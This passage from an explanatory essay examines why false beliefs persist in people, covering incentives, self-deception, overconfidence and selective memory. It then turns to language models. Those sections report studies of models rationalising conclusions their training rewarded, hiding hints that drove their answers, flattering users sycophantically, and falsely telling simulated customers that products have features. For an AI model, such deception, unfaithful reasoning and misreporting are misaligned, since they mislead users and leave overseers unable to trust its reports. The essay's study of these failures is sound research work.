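These results support Caplan's view that people take more care when they stand to lose something by being wrong, but they also weaken some of his evidence. A person who gives the right answer when offered a dollar for it probably didn't hold the false belief very firmly, and may not have held it at all. Some of the errors that surveys record may therefore be closer to shows of loyalty than to sincere mistakes. But payment can also hide a sincere belief, since a man who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures may still give the official number to collect the money.

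Payment has been less effective on harder questions. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) gave 3,050 Americans a table like Kahan's, showing whether cases rose or fell in cities that required masks. Two-thirds of them knew beforehand that they could earn $1 for reading it correctly. The payment changed the share of correct answers by about a tenth of a percentage point. Chung and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier findings.

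The difference between the tasks may explain much of this. Offering a dollar can get people who know that unemployment fell to say so, but it doesn't show them how to compare 223 out of 298 with 107 out of 128. Payment may still have reduced political bias a little. Among less numerate people, the estimated bias was 4 points without payment and disappeared with payment. Among more numerate people, it fell from 15 points to 9. Either reduction could have been due to chance.

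Those estimates also offer some support for Kahan's side, since more numerate people were more biased both with and without payment, though the difference was statistically significant only among people who could earn the dollar. But political bias oddly appeared only among people who took the numeracy test after reading the table, not before, which makes all these figures less reliable.

The payment experiments are good evidence that what people say about political facts depends on what a wrong answer costs them. They are weaker evidence that sincere beliefs change in the same way, because a survey payment gives people a reason to be accurate but no new information or time to look for it. Caplan's committee member, by contrast, has time to read the reports, question the experts and change his mind before the vote, and the $1,367 at stake gives him a reason to do so.

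## How do flattering beliefs survive costly mistakes?

A voter can keep a pleasant belief about tariffs because he loses nothing by being wrong. But people also overrate themselves in jobs where doing so loses them money. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), Huffman, Raymond and Shvets studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with strong financial incentives. The managers learned each time how they had done relative to the others, but still made overconfident predictions about how they would do next.

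Such a belief should not last, according to the rough formula for corrective pressure, because the situation keeps arising and the manager bears the loss. It could still last if the benefits of overconfidence made up for the losses, or if people forgot their bad results or blamed them on something else.

### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A man who knows he is lying may give himself away by hesitating or looking nervous. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because someone who believes his own false claim doesn't show these signs. It also spares him the mental effort of lying. A salesman who wrongly believes his firm makes the best vacuum cleaner can say so without looking nervous or making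 that effort.

If this is right, people should become more confident when they can gain by persuading others, and that confidence should make them more persuasive. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested both predictions. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and an honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning a small prize.

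Two people in every four are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 per cent. The average was 57.8 per cent among people who didn't know about the meetings and 62.0 per cent among those who did. This difference is only just statistically significant, and it stops being significant without one person who estimated 5 per cent. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 54.4 against 60.8 per cent.

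To test the second prediction, the researchers had to change people's confidence without changing their ability. They gave each contestant feedback that was right three times in four, so some people with poor scores got good news by chance and some with good scores got bad news. Each contestant then met four "employers" and told them how likely he thought it was that he had scored in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points. At that rate, the 4.2 points of confidence that people gained from expecting the meetings would raise an employer's estimate by only about 1.3 points.

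In a third of the sessions, the employers first read a short guide to spotting lies. These employers seemed to respond to contestants' real performance rather than their confidence, which would mean that self-deception works less well on a careful audience. But the feedback in those sessions happened to be right almost every time, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of performance.

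Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that made good news more likely. So a person who wants to persuade others may end up with evidence that supports their flattering opinion of themselves.

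### Overconfidence in contests

Overconfidence can also be useful when it doesn't fool anyone else. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) imagine two animals that want the same food. Each estimates its own strength and its rival's, with some error about the rival, and claims the food if it thinks it is stronger. If only one claims the food, it eats without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the food.

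Suppose the food is worth 10 units of energy and a fight costs each animal 4. One animal seems to be slightly weaker than its rival. If it claims the food anyway, there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will stay away, and if they fight, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will turn out to be the stronger after all. Its average gain from claiming the food is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4) = 3

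An animal with an unbiased view of its own strength leaves the food alone, while an overconfident one claims it and gains 3 units on average. If the food were worth only 2 units, an animal that claimed it would lose about 1.6 units on average, and the unbiased animal would do better.

Johnson and Fowler simulated such animals competing over many generations. The population became overconfident when the benefit of the prize was more than about 0.7 times the harm from a fight, and underconfident when it was less. Unbiased animals could take over only if the benefit and the harm were exactly in balance. The most successful bias was larger when rivals were harder to judge.

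However, the animals in this model follow a crude rule, since they only compare strengths. A more capable agent could work out its average gain and would claim the 10 units of food without overrating itself. Johnson and Fowler similarly describe overconfidence as a short cut that leads animals to act as if they had done a much more demanding calculation.

Natural selection may reward very few other false beliefs. Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed the candidates in *The evolution of misbelief* (2009) and, according to Johnson and Fowler, found only one compelling case, *positive illusions*. These are people's exaggerated views of their own qualities, their control over events and their safety from harm. If so, most lasting false beliefs survive because nothing corrects them, rather than because they help people have more children. Even overconfidence may now do more harm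 than good in settings such as war, where the losses from fighting may have grown relative to what the winner gains.

### Forgetting the bad news

People can also learn the truth about themselves and later stop believing it. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) studied how people's beliefs changed after they received feedback, and found that good news had a lasting effect while the effect of bad news faded.

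*Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) describes an experiment in which Zimmermann asked people to recall feedback on an intelligence test. Those who had done badly were more likely to say they couldn't remember, although there were only three things to remember and they could never earn more by giving that answer. The bias was smaller when people had a financial incentive to hold accurate beliefs, which suggests that some of those who said they couldn't remember could have kept the bad news in mind if they had had more reason to.

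More feedback doesn't help someone who forgets selectively. Suppose a chess player wins half his games, remembers every win and forgets half his defeats. After 100 games he remembers 50 wins and 25 defeats, so he concludes that he wins two games in three. After 1,000 games he remembers 500 wins and 250 defeats and reaches the same conclusion with more confidence. He could correct it by recording his results or by realizing how many defeats he forgets.

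The managers in the tournament seem to have had the same problem. Huffman and his colleagues found that the managers remembered their past performance as better than it was, and that individual managers' overconfidence was linked to these memories. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a memory biased towards pleasant experiences can, in the long run, lead people to behave as if they had a fixed, inflated view of themselves.

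### Blaming the conditions

A person who remembers every result may still blame the bad ones on something other than himself. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, modeled someone who does this consistently. They assume that he is certain his ability is higher than it is and never revises that opinion. Real people are rarely so stubborn, but the assumption stands in for forces such as selective memory. The researchers also cite evidence that truck drivers persistently overestimate how productive they will be.

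Suppose a baker opens a shop in a new town. His average monthly profit, in thousands of pounds, is

profit = ability + conditions − 0.2 × (effort − conditions)²

Here *conditions* is how much the town cares about good bread. The last term is what the baker loses when his effort doesn't suit the town, whether he takes more trouble than his customers will pay for or too little. His ability and conditions are both 5. He starts with the right idea of conditions and puts in an effort of 5, so he makes a profit of 10. But he thinks his ability is 6, so he expected 11.

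Since he won't blame himself, he looks for an estimate of conditions, *c*, that would explain a profit of 10:

6 + *c* − 0.2 × (5 − *c*)² = 10

The answer is about 4.15, which is too low by 0.85. If he had to keep his effort at 5, his mistake would stop there and would not reduce his profit. But he now thinks he is taking too much trouble over bread for a town that doesn't appreciate it, so he cuts his effort to 4.15. He expects to make 10.15 and makes only 9.85, because his effort no longer suits the town. He blames conditions again. If he stays at each level of effort long enough for random ups and downs to average out, and for the latest results to outweigh the earlier ones, he continues like this:

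| Effort | Profit he expects | Profit he makes | New estimate of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 4.15 |
| 4.15 | 10.15 | 9.85 | 3.87 |
| 3.87 | 9.87 | 9.74 | 3.75 |
| 3.75 | 9.75 | 9.69 | 3.69 |

He stops revising his estimate when he makes what he expects to make. If his estimate is too low by *x*, he expects 11 − *x* and makes 10 − 0.2*x*², so he settles where

11 − *x* = 10 − 0.2*x*²

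This gives an error of about 1.38. (The equation's other solution, 3.62, is larger than his error ever gets.) He now expects a profit of 9.62 and makes that on average, so his accounts give him no reason to doubt himself, although his error costs him about £380 a month.

Larger losses also make the baker's error worse. If the penalty for unsuitable effort were 0.24 times the squared gap instead of 0.2, his error would settle at 1.67 and he would lose about £670 a month. In the formula for corrective pressure, a larger loss puts more pressure on the false belief. But the baker blames conditions for the whole loss, so a larger loss only makes him more pessimistic about the town.

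A baker who underrates himself does much less damage than an overconfident one. Suppose he thinks his ability is 4. He expects a profit of 9, makes 10, and decides that conditions are 1.38 better than he thought. When he raises his effort to match, he does worse than he expects, so he lowers his estimate of conditions again. He settles at an error of 0.85 and loses about £150 a month. His disappointing results move his estimate back towards the truth, whereas the overconfident baker's lead him further from it.

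Overconfidence can even make people give up too early. The overconfident baker thinks the best he can do in this town is 9.62, so he would close the shop for a job that paid 9.8, although the shop would make 10 if he ran it properly.

Heidhues and colleagues see a similar pattern in offices. A manager who is disappointed with an employee supervises him more closely and gives him duller work. The employee loses motivation and does worse, which seems to confirm the manager's low opinion. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that participants in the laboratory formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, as the theory predicts, and that letting a biased person experiment and gather new information sometimes made things worse.

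The baker could discover his mistake by deliberately raising his effort and keeping it there long enough to see the average result. At an effort of 4.62, one more than he thinks is best, he expects his profit to fall from 9.62 to 9.42, but it would rise to 9.97. If his ability is 6, no estimate of conditions fits both results, while an ability of 5 and conditions of 5 fit both exactly. The test works because his ability adds the same amount to his profit at any level of effort, so the difference between the two results depends only on conditions.

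He doesn't want to run this test because he expects it to cost him £200 a month. He is like the woman who avoids oysters, except that he gets new results every month. His early months provide some of the same evidence, since he earned more when he worked harder, but the low-effort months eventually outnumber them. If he is completely certain of his ability, as Heidhues and colleagues assume, he would learn even from the test only that one of his beliefs was wrong. A real baker with a little doubt about his ability could work out which one.

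The same false belief would do no harm in a different business. If profit depended only on effort and the sum of ability and conditions, the baker would underrate conditions by exactly as much as he overrated his ability. He would still have the sum right and choose the best level of effort, and he would never discover either error from his results.

### Bulletproof villagers

A false belief that endangers the people who act on it can also survive if it helps their group. In 2012, Hutu militias based in the forest were raiding the villages around Bulambika, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In May they killed 32 people in a neighbouring village. One evening that year, an elder of Bulambika dreamed that his ancestors taught him to make the village's young men bulletproof. He made a powder from roots, plants and animal organs and gave it to a goat. Other villagers shot at the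 goat, and it survived.

After the ritual, the young men began to stay and fight when the militia came, at first with only machetes. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra (2017), in *Why Being Wrong Can Be Right*, report that by March 2015 the village had been at peace for two years.

Some of the young men died of gunshot wounds, but this did not discredit the spell, which was supposed to work only for people who kept certain rules. The rules for such spells include not drinking rainwater, not eating cucumbers and not stealing from civilians. When a man died, the others could conclude that he had broken a rule, since he could not deny it and nobody could easily check. People explain failed rainmaking rituals in much the same way, by blaming a broken taboo.

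Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra explain how the belief could help a village with a simple game. Two defenders each choose an effort, *e*₁ and *e*₂, of up to 1. Both benefit by √(*e*₁*e*₂), so each one's effort is worth more when the other also fights hard. Effort really costs a defender half its square, but someone who believes in the spell thinks it costs only half as much as that. The efforts and true payoffs work out as follows:

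| | Efforts | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither believes | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.375 each |
| Both believe | 1 and 1 | 0.5 each |
| Only the first believes | 0.84 and 0.59 | 0.354 and 0.530 |

Without the spell, both hold back, because each bears the whole burden of his own effort but gets only part of the benefit. When both believe, they fight as hard as is best for the pair, and both are better off. But a sceptic who fights beside a believer does better than anyone else in the table, while the believer does worse than if neither had believed. If villagers copied whichever neighbour was doing best, the belief would therefore tend to die out within a village.

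The belief can last if villages that hold it defeat or outlive villages that don't, or if other villages copy them. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra think competition between groups is unusually strong in eastern Congo, where groups are small, few people move between them, and fighting is frequent. They found that 46 of the 53 active armed groups they had information on used this kind of magic.

This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it may seem. Bulambika is a single case, and the peace that followed the ritual may have had other causes. The seven groups that did not use magic include the FDLR, the militia that had raided the area unopposed for years, so a group could evidently fight well without magic. All seven have Rwandan origins or ties, and the other groups may use magic mainly because their members grew up in places where almost everyone believed in it.

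## Do language models reason toward conclusions they favour?

A language model can write an argument that looks just like motivated reasoning, although it has no friends to lose and nobody has shown that it has self-esteem to defend. In people, the overconfident baker protects a flattering opinion of himself, and someone who misreads a table about gun control may be protecting his place among his friends.

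Suppose a model is given the table of cities with and without a handgun ban and wrongly answers that the ban reduced crime. It may be copying a mistake that is common in its training text. It may be answering as a liberal Democrat because the user told it to. Or its training may have rewarded the conclusion that bans work, whatever the numbers showed, so that it now reasons toward that conclusion. Only the last of these would be the model's own motivated reasoning.

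Researchers can tell whether a model's bias comes from a role, the training reward or copying by changing one thing at a time. If removing the user's instruction removes the bias, the bias was part of a role. If rewarding the opposite conclusion in training reverses the bias, it came from the reward, since copying would produce the same bias under either reward.

### Rerunning human experiments on models

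If models copied human bias, they would respond to the same cues as people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models the materials from four political experiments of 2013 to 2016, which had 8,558 human participants. The topics included an energy law, fracking, immigration and tax cuts.

The original researchers had tried to push people either towards their party's position or towards accuracy. In the energy experiment, participants who learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. Those who learned that they would have to justify their opinion answered much like people who got no warning.

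The four experiments had 73 versions in all. To compare models with people, the team used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often the two agree about which of a pair of versions drew more support. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, and −1 if they never agree. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, which means the model agreed with people on roughly three pairs in four. The same model scored −0.26 on an experiment about oil drilling and immigration. Only 3 of the 22 correlations that the team could calculate were positive and statistically significant.

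Many models also declined to answer. The team dropped a model from an experiment if more than a tenth of its answers to any version were missing. Only three of the ten models stayed in all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was dropped from every one.

The models weren't simply more objective than people, either. In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the strength of the arguments for and against a policy. People's support for a policy closely followed their ratings, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90, and the correlations were lower for every model.

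These results are evidence against simple copying, but only weak evidence about whether models have biases of their own. The models have no party, so a warning about justifying their party affiliation is unlikely to motivate them. Most of the answers were also opinions about policy, which can't show a false belief. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, and some may have been trained on the old policy debates.

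### Models that play a partisan

Language models take sides when a prompt gives them political views. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told models to respond either as a neutral social media user or as one with left- or right-leaning views. Models in the neutral role generally did not endorse messages that contained persuasion techniques. When given political views, models became more polarized in what they endorsed, particularly for those messages.

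Pate and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings of this kind, including work by Saloni Dash and others on models with assigned political affiliations. They suggest that any motivation a model displays may depend heavily on its assigned character. But when they gave some models demographic descriptions in one of the four experiments, the answers still didn't match people's. A model can therefore become more partisan without imitating real partisans well.

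A political prompt can also change how a model argues. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added left- or right-leaning prefixes to political questions and had another model check the answers for *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. The share of Llama 3.3's answers judged to contain paltering rose from 0 to 19 per cent.

A model that endorses a message when told to answer as a conservative and rejects it when told to answer as a liberal can't be reporting its own view both times. It is following the prompt, so the change in its answers doesn't show that it holds a false belief.

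### When training rewards a conclusion

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came closer to giving a model a bias of its own. They used reinforcement learning on Llama 3 8B, a small model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer. One setting rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. Four others each rewarded a consistent preference for safe bets, risky bets, immediate benefits or delayed benefits. The reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

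After training, the researchers gave each model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour. For example, they told a model trained to prefer immediate benefits to choose whatever was best in the long run. In one case it took the immediate benefit anyway, reasoning that it might not need the later one in a year. Another model concluded that writing a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to fight racism.

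Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated their reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose in all five settings. One of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and gave a score within one point of Gemini's on 46.

The best evidence that the bias came from the reward is that it appeared in both directions. Models rationalised the kind of bet they had learned to prefer, whether safe or risky. A bias learned from human writing would probably have favoured only one kind.

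A simplified calculation shows how reward could teach a model to rationalize without anyone intending it. Suppose a model weighs the options honestly in 90 per cent of its attempts and rationalizes in the other 10 per cent, starting from the rewarded answer and looking for reasons to give it. Rationalizing always leads to the rewarded answer, while honest weighing leads to it half the time. If each round of training keeps only the attempts that reach that answer, the odds of rationalizing double every round, and the share of rationalized attempts rises to 18 per cent after one round and 99 per cent after ten. If training rewarded true answers instead, and honest weighing found them more often than rationalizing did, the same process would favour honest weighing.

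Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning could still be faithful if the model accurately described a biased process. The model's claim that its choice follows the principles is false, though preferring a benefit now to a larger one later is not itself a factual mistake. Howe and Carroll didn't examine what the model represented internally, so their results show that it made false statements, but not whether it believed them.

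The written excuses misled another model. A copy of the original Llama often recognized a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning, and this happened more often as training went on. Gemini made this mistake less often, on at most 2 of about 60 examples.

The experiment used one small model and ran each version once, so it doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. The main prompt also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles, which may have encouraged excuses. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but in most settings the models still followed the principles less as training continued. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on examples that conflict with its later instructions. They don't know whether a small share of such examples would have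 a similar effect.

### Looking for the bias inside the model

A model that settles on an answer first and finds reasons afterwards may show signs of this in its internal activity before it writes anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such signs in three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They asked the models thousands of multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer the researchers attributed to the model, or a label marking one option as correct.

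They called a response *motivated* if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, and *aligned* if the model would have chosen that option anyway. They left out responses that mentioned the hint. Then they trained small programs called *probes* to predict from the model's internal activity whether a response was motivated or aligned.

Each probe was scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored between 65 and 82 per cent. In the narrower task of telling motivated responses from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the whole written argument. Probes that used the activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama.

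The hint also seemed to fade and return. In one test on Qwen, a probe identified the hinted option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, its accuracy fell to around 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, and near the end it rose to 95 per cent. This fits the idea that the model returns to a conclusion it had from the beginning. But Mirtaheri and Belkin say they still need to test whether the model's reasoning depends on what the probes detect.

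Switching to a hinted answer can also be sensible. Suppose a model gives option B a 50 per cent chance of being right, A 30 per cent, and C and D 10 per cent each. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong option, says A. The chance that A is right should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84

The model should switch to A. It misleads the reader only if it presents the answer as the result of its own calculation and never mentions the expert. The experiment therefore shows a fault in the models' explanations, which leave out a real cause of their answers, but it doesn't show that the models weigh evidence badly or end up with a false belief. The prompt also supplied the favoured conclusion, so the results don't show whether reward had made the models so ready to follow it.

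### When agreement pays better than truth

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices which replies they like. If people prefer replies that agree with them, training can encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. The model then loses nothing by making a false statement and may score higher for it, while any harm falls on the user.

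*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured the incentive to agree with users on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average than the corrections.

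In the standard mathematical model of this training, if one reply scores one point more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by *e*^β, where β is how strongly training optimises for reward. Suppose a language model agrees with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time before training, and agreement always scores one point more than correction. Afterwards, it will agree 40 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 65 per cent if β is 2. On the other 60 to 70 per cent of questions, the same pressure would make the model more truthful.

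Agreeing with a false claim is different from coming to believe it. Liang and colleagues tried to measure both in a simulated shop where an assistant advised customers. They compared Llama models before and after training for customer satisfaction. When the assistant had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 claimed that the product had it 12 per cent of the time before training and 68 per cent after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 21 to 85 per cent.

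Liang and colleagues estimated what the models believed from the probabilities they gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. After training, the models' claims to customers followed these probabilities much less closely. The researchers conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, and had mostly not become confused about it. This is the clearest case here of models making false statements without believing them, though the multiple-choice answers are also model outputs and may not capture everything the models represent.

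The comparison between language models and people has limits. Believing his own pitch may keep a salesman from looking nervous, but a model that communicates in text has no face that could reveal a lie, so training can make its pitch more persuasive without changing its beliefs. Training might start to change those beliefs if developers penalized models whenever a probe detected a lie, because a model that had come to believe the false claim might escape the penalty.

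### Overrating their own work

Models' predictions about themselves provide stronger evidence of false belief. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then gave each finished solution to another copy of the model that wrote it. The copy could read the code but not run it, and was asked how likely the solution was to work.

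| Model | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models usually became less confident partway through a task, but the drop did little to distinguish successes from failures. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average predicted chance of success had fallen to 17 per cent, below its true success rate. Its confidence had fallen slightly more on tasks it went on to complete successfully than on those it failed.

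The models seem to have made these errors because they were too easily impressed by plausible code, whoever had written it. The errors resemble human vanity, but vanity doesn't explain them well. When models judged one another's solutions, GPT rated its own 23 percentage points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own. The models were overconfident in every combination. In one case, before seeing a solution, a model correctly identified a task's main risk and estimated a 45 per cent chance of success. It raised the estimate to 82 per cent after seeing a neat solution, which then failed.

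A model may predict its own success without acting on that prediction. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in series. A model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that knew which tasks it could do would make about 50 cents per contract offered.

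Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. All the models overestimated it, and their choices were roughly those that would have been sensible if the estimates had been right. The models therefore seem to have acted on their false estimates rather than merely stating them. However, each model gave its estimate alongside its decision, so it may have chosen partly to fit the number.

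The models had access to the results of all their earlier contracts, but they differed in how much they learned from them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. After failing about half the tasks, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

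The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this test because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances. But in a separate test on longer tasks, models that reasoned first were no better at predicting their success. Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be better at this.

Neither team established why the models are overconfident. The models may have copied confident human writing, or training may have rewarded a confident tone. A simpler possibility is that nothing corrected them. If training scores only whether the code works, a model's estimate of its chances of success doesn't affect the score. Kaddour and colleagues cite research that adds a reward for accurate confidence, which would train that estimate directly. By contrast, what Claude learned from its failed contracts did not change its parameters, so it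 would start a new series with its original overconfidence.

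## Would a capable AI repair its own blind spots?

A more capable system than Claude might correct its own overconfidence. It could notice that it kept trusting neat code that turned out to be wrong, work out why, and change how it judges code. If capable AI systems do this routinely, a false belief that survives training may not last long afterwards. The remaining errors would be *blind spots*, lasting errors that a system's own checks do not detect.

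### Reasons to expect repair

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share some subsidiary aims, including accurate beliefs. A system that aims to win at chess and one that aims to cure a disease will both do worse if they misjudge the results of their actions. Each therefore has reason to seek beliefs that help it reach its goal, even if it doesn't value truth for its own sake. The argument covers only beliefs that bear on the goal, so it gives the chess system no reason to correct a false belief about the Great Wall.

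In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem that makes part of this exact: free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Suppose an agent has written a program and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it works. Releasing a working program gains 10 points, releasing a broken one loses 20, and holding it back gains nothing. If the agent has to decide now, it should release the program, for an expected gain of

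0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If a free test would show whether the program works, the agent can run it and release the program only if it passes. The expected gain rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The general proof rests on the fact that an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. If *e* is the result of the test and *a* an action, then

Σ P(*e*) max E[*U* | *a*, *e*] ≥ max Σ P(*e*) E[*U* | *a*, *e*]

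where each sum runs over the possible results and each maximum is over actions. On the left the agent chooses after seeing the result, and on the right it chooses before. The two sides are equal when no result would change its choice.

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence uses no resources and has no side effects, and that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. It also measures the gain by the agent's own probabilities, so if the agent misunderstands the test and takes a pass for a failure, the test can do harm even though the agent expects to benefit.

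The Goodfire post of August 2026 describes how a trained model might repair a blind spot. Suppose a quirk of the training data taught a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with the digit 2. The model also learned a sound general method, since it had to get the other digits right. Later it uses a wrong logarithm while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation fails. The model traces the failure to the logarithm and recalculates it without assuming that the first digit is 2.

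A capable AI might not even need the bridge to detect its mistake. The logarithm of 50 to base 10 is about 1.7. A model that wrote 2.7 could detect the mistake immediately by raising 10 to that power, which gives about 500 instead of 50.

The post compares this to the rush of adrenaline that helps people escape from tigers but hinders them in a maths exam. People who want to pass learn to calm themselves. By contrast, a model that noticed it wanted to make users dependent on it would judge that desire by its other desires, and might see nothing to correct. The post limits the claim about abilities to flaws small enough that the model can still think clearly enough to see what is going wrong.

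### When a check doesn't seem worth its cost

Checking a belief takes time and computing power, so an agent has to choose which beliefs to check. Suppose each check lowers its score by 5 points and finding an error raises it by 1,000. A check is then worth running if the chance of an error is above 0.5 per cent. An agent that puts the chance at 0.1 per cent expects to gain 1 point and lose 5, so it skips the check. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the check would have raised its score by 95 points on average. The agent has pursued its goal sensibly but left any error in place, because it estimated the value of the check using the same beliefs that the check might overturn.

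A little doubt about its own reliability would change the agent's mind. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that errors of this kind affect 0.1 per cent of its beliefs, but gives a 5 per cent chance to a rate of 10 per cent. The overall chance that any one belief is wrong is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

A check now has an expected gain of about 6 points and is worth running. If the check finds an error, the agent should become about 84 per cent sure that the higher rate is the true one, and will then check many more beliefs.

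If the first check finds no error, though, the agent's doubt shrinks slightly. After three such checks on different beliefs, a fourth has an expected gain of less than 5 points, and an agent that considers one check at a time will stop. Even at a true error rate of 10 per cent, three checks in a row will find no error 73 per cent of the time. A more patient agent would continue longer because it would also count what it learns from each check about all its other beliefs. An agent with no doubt at all would never start checking, and one with a dogmatic prior like AIXI's would refuse a check that it expected to end in disaster, even if no points were deducted for checking.

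Making checks easier to run helps a good deal. If the check took away half a point, even the agent that put the chance of an error at 0.1 per cent would run it. Computers make many checks very easy, such as rerunning a calculation or testing a program on a thousand inputs. They don't help in the same way with baking a hundred cakes or following patients for ten years.

A check can also fail because the checker has the same fault as the system it checks. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, only 1 per cent get past both, but if the second is a copy of the first and misses the same ones, 10 per cent still get through. KataGo's defenders ran into a version of this problem when more search did not protect the program, because the search relied on the same wrong evaluation of the ring.

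Some errors never cause a problem that the agent could notice. The false rule about logarithms conflicts with everything else the model has learned about powers of ten, but the woman who avoids oysters eats well without them and sees no sign of her mistake. The overconfident baker does see disappointing results, but he blames the town for them. The repair method in the Goodfire post starts from a visible failure, so it would not help the woman and might make the baker's error worse.

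### People who see bias only in others

People have the motive that Omohundro describes and a considerable ability to reflect, so they offer some evidence on whether the two are enough to repair blind spots. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues coined the term *bias blind spot* for people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. One explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find no sign of bias because most biases work without the person noticing.

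In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether more able people have smaller blind spots about their own biases. In two studies, participants read descriptions of well-known errors of judgment, such as rating a decision by its outcome, and said how prone they and other people were to each. Participants generally thought others more prone to these errors than themselves. This gap was no smaller among people with greater cognitive ability or a more reflective style of thinking, and if anything it was slightly larger among the more able participants.

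An able person who thinks himself less biased than average might be right. But participants who showed no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so admitting that one is probably biased does little to remove the bias. The studies concern what people report about themselves after a short description. Someone paid to find his own errors, with records of his past judgments, might do better.

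### Errors in a model's own answer

Language models have a similar-looking gap, and researchers can measure it more directly because they can put the same mistake in two places. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one simple example, either the user or the model has said that 1 + 1 equals 3, and everything else stays the same. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own evidently has the information needed to correct both.

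The errors ranged from trivial slips like this one to faulty steps in mathematical solutions. Tsui's measure of the blind spot compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error) / (success after the user's error)

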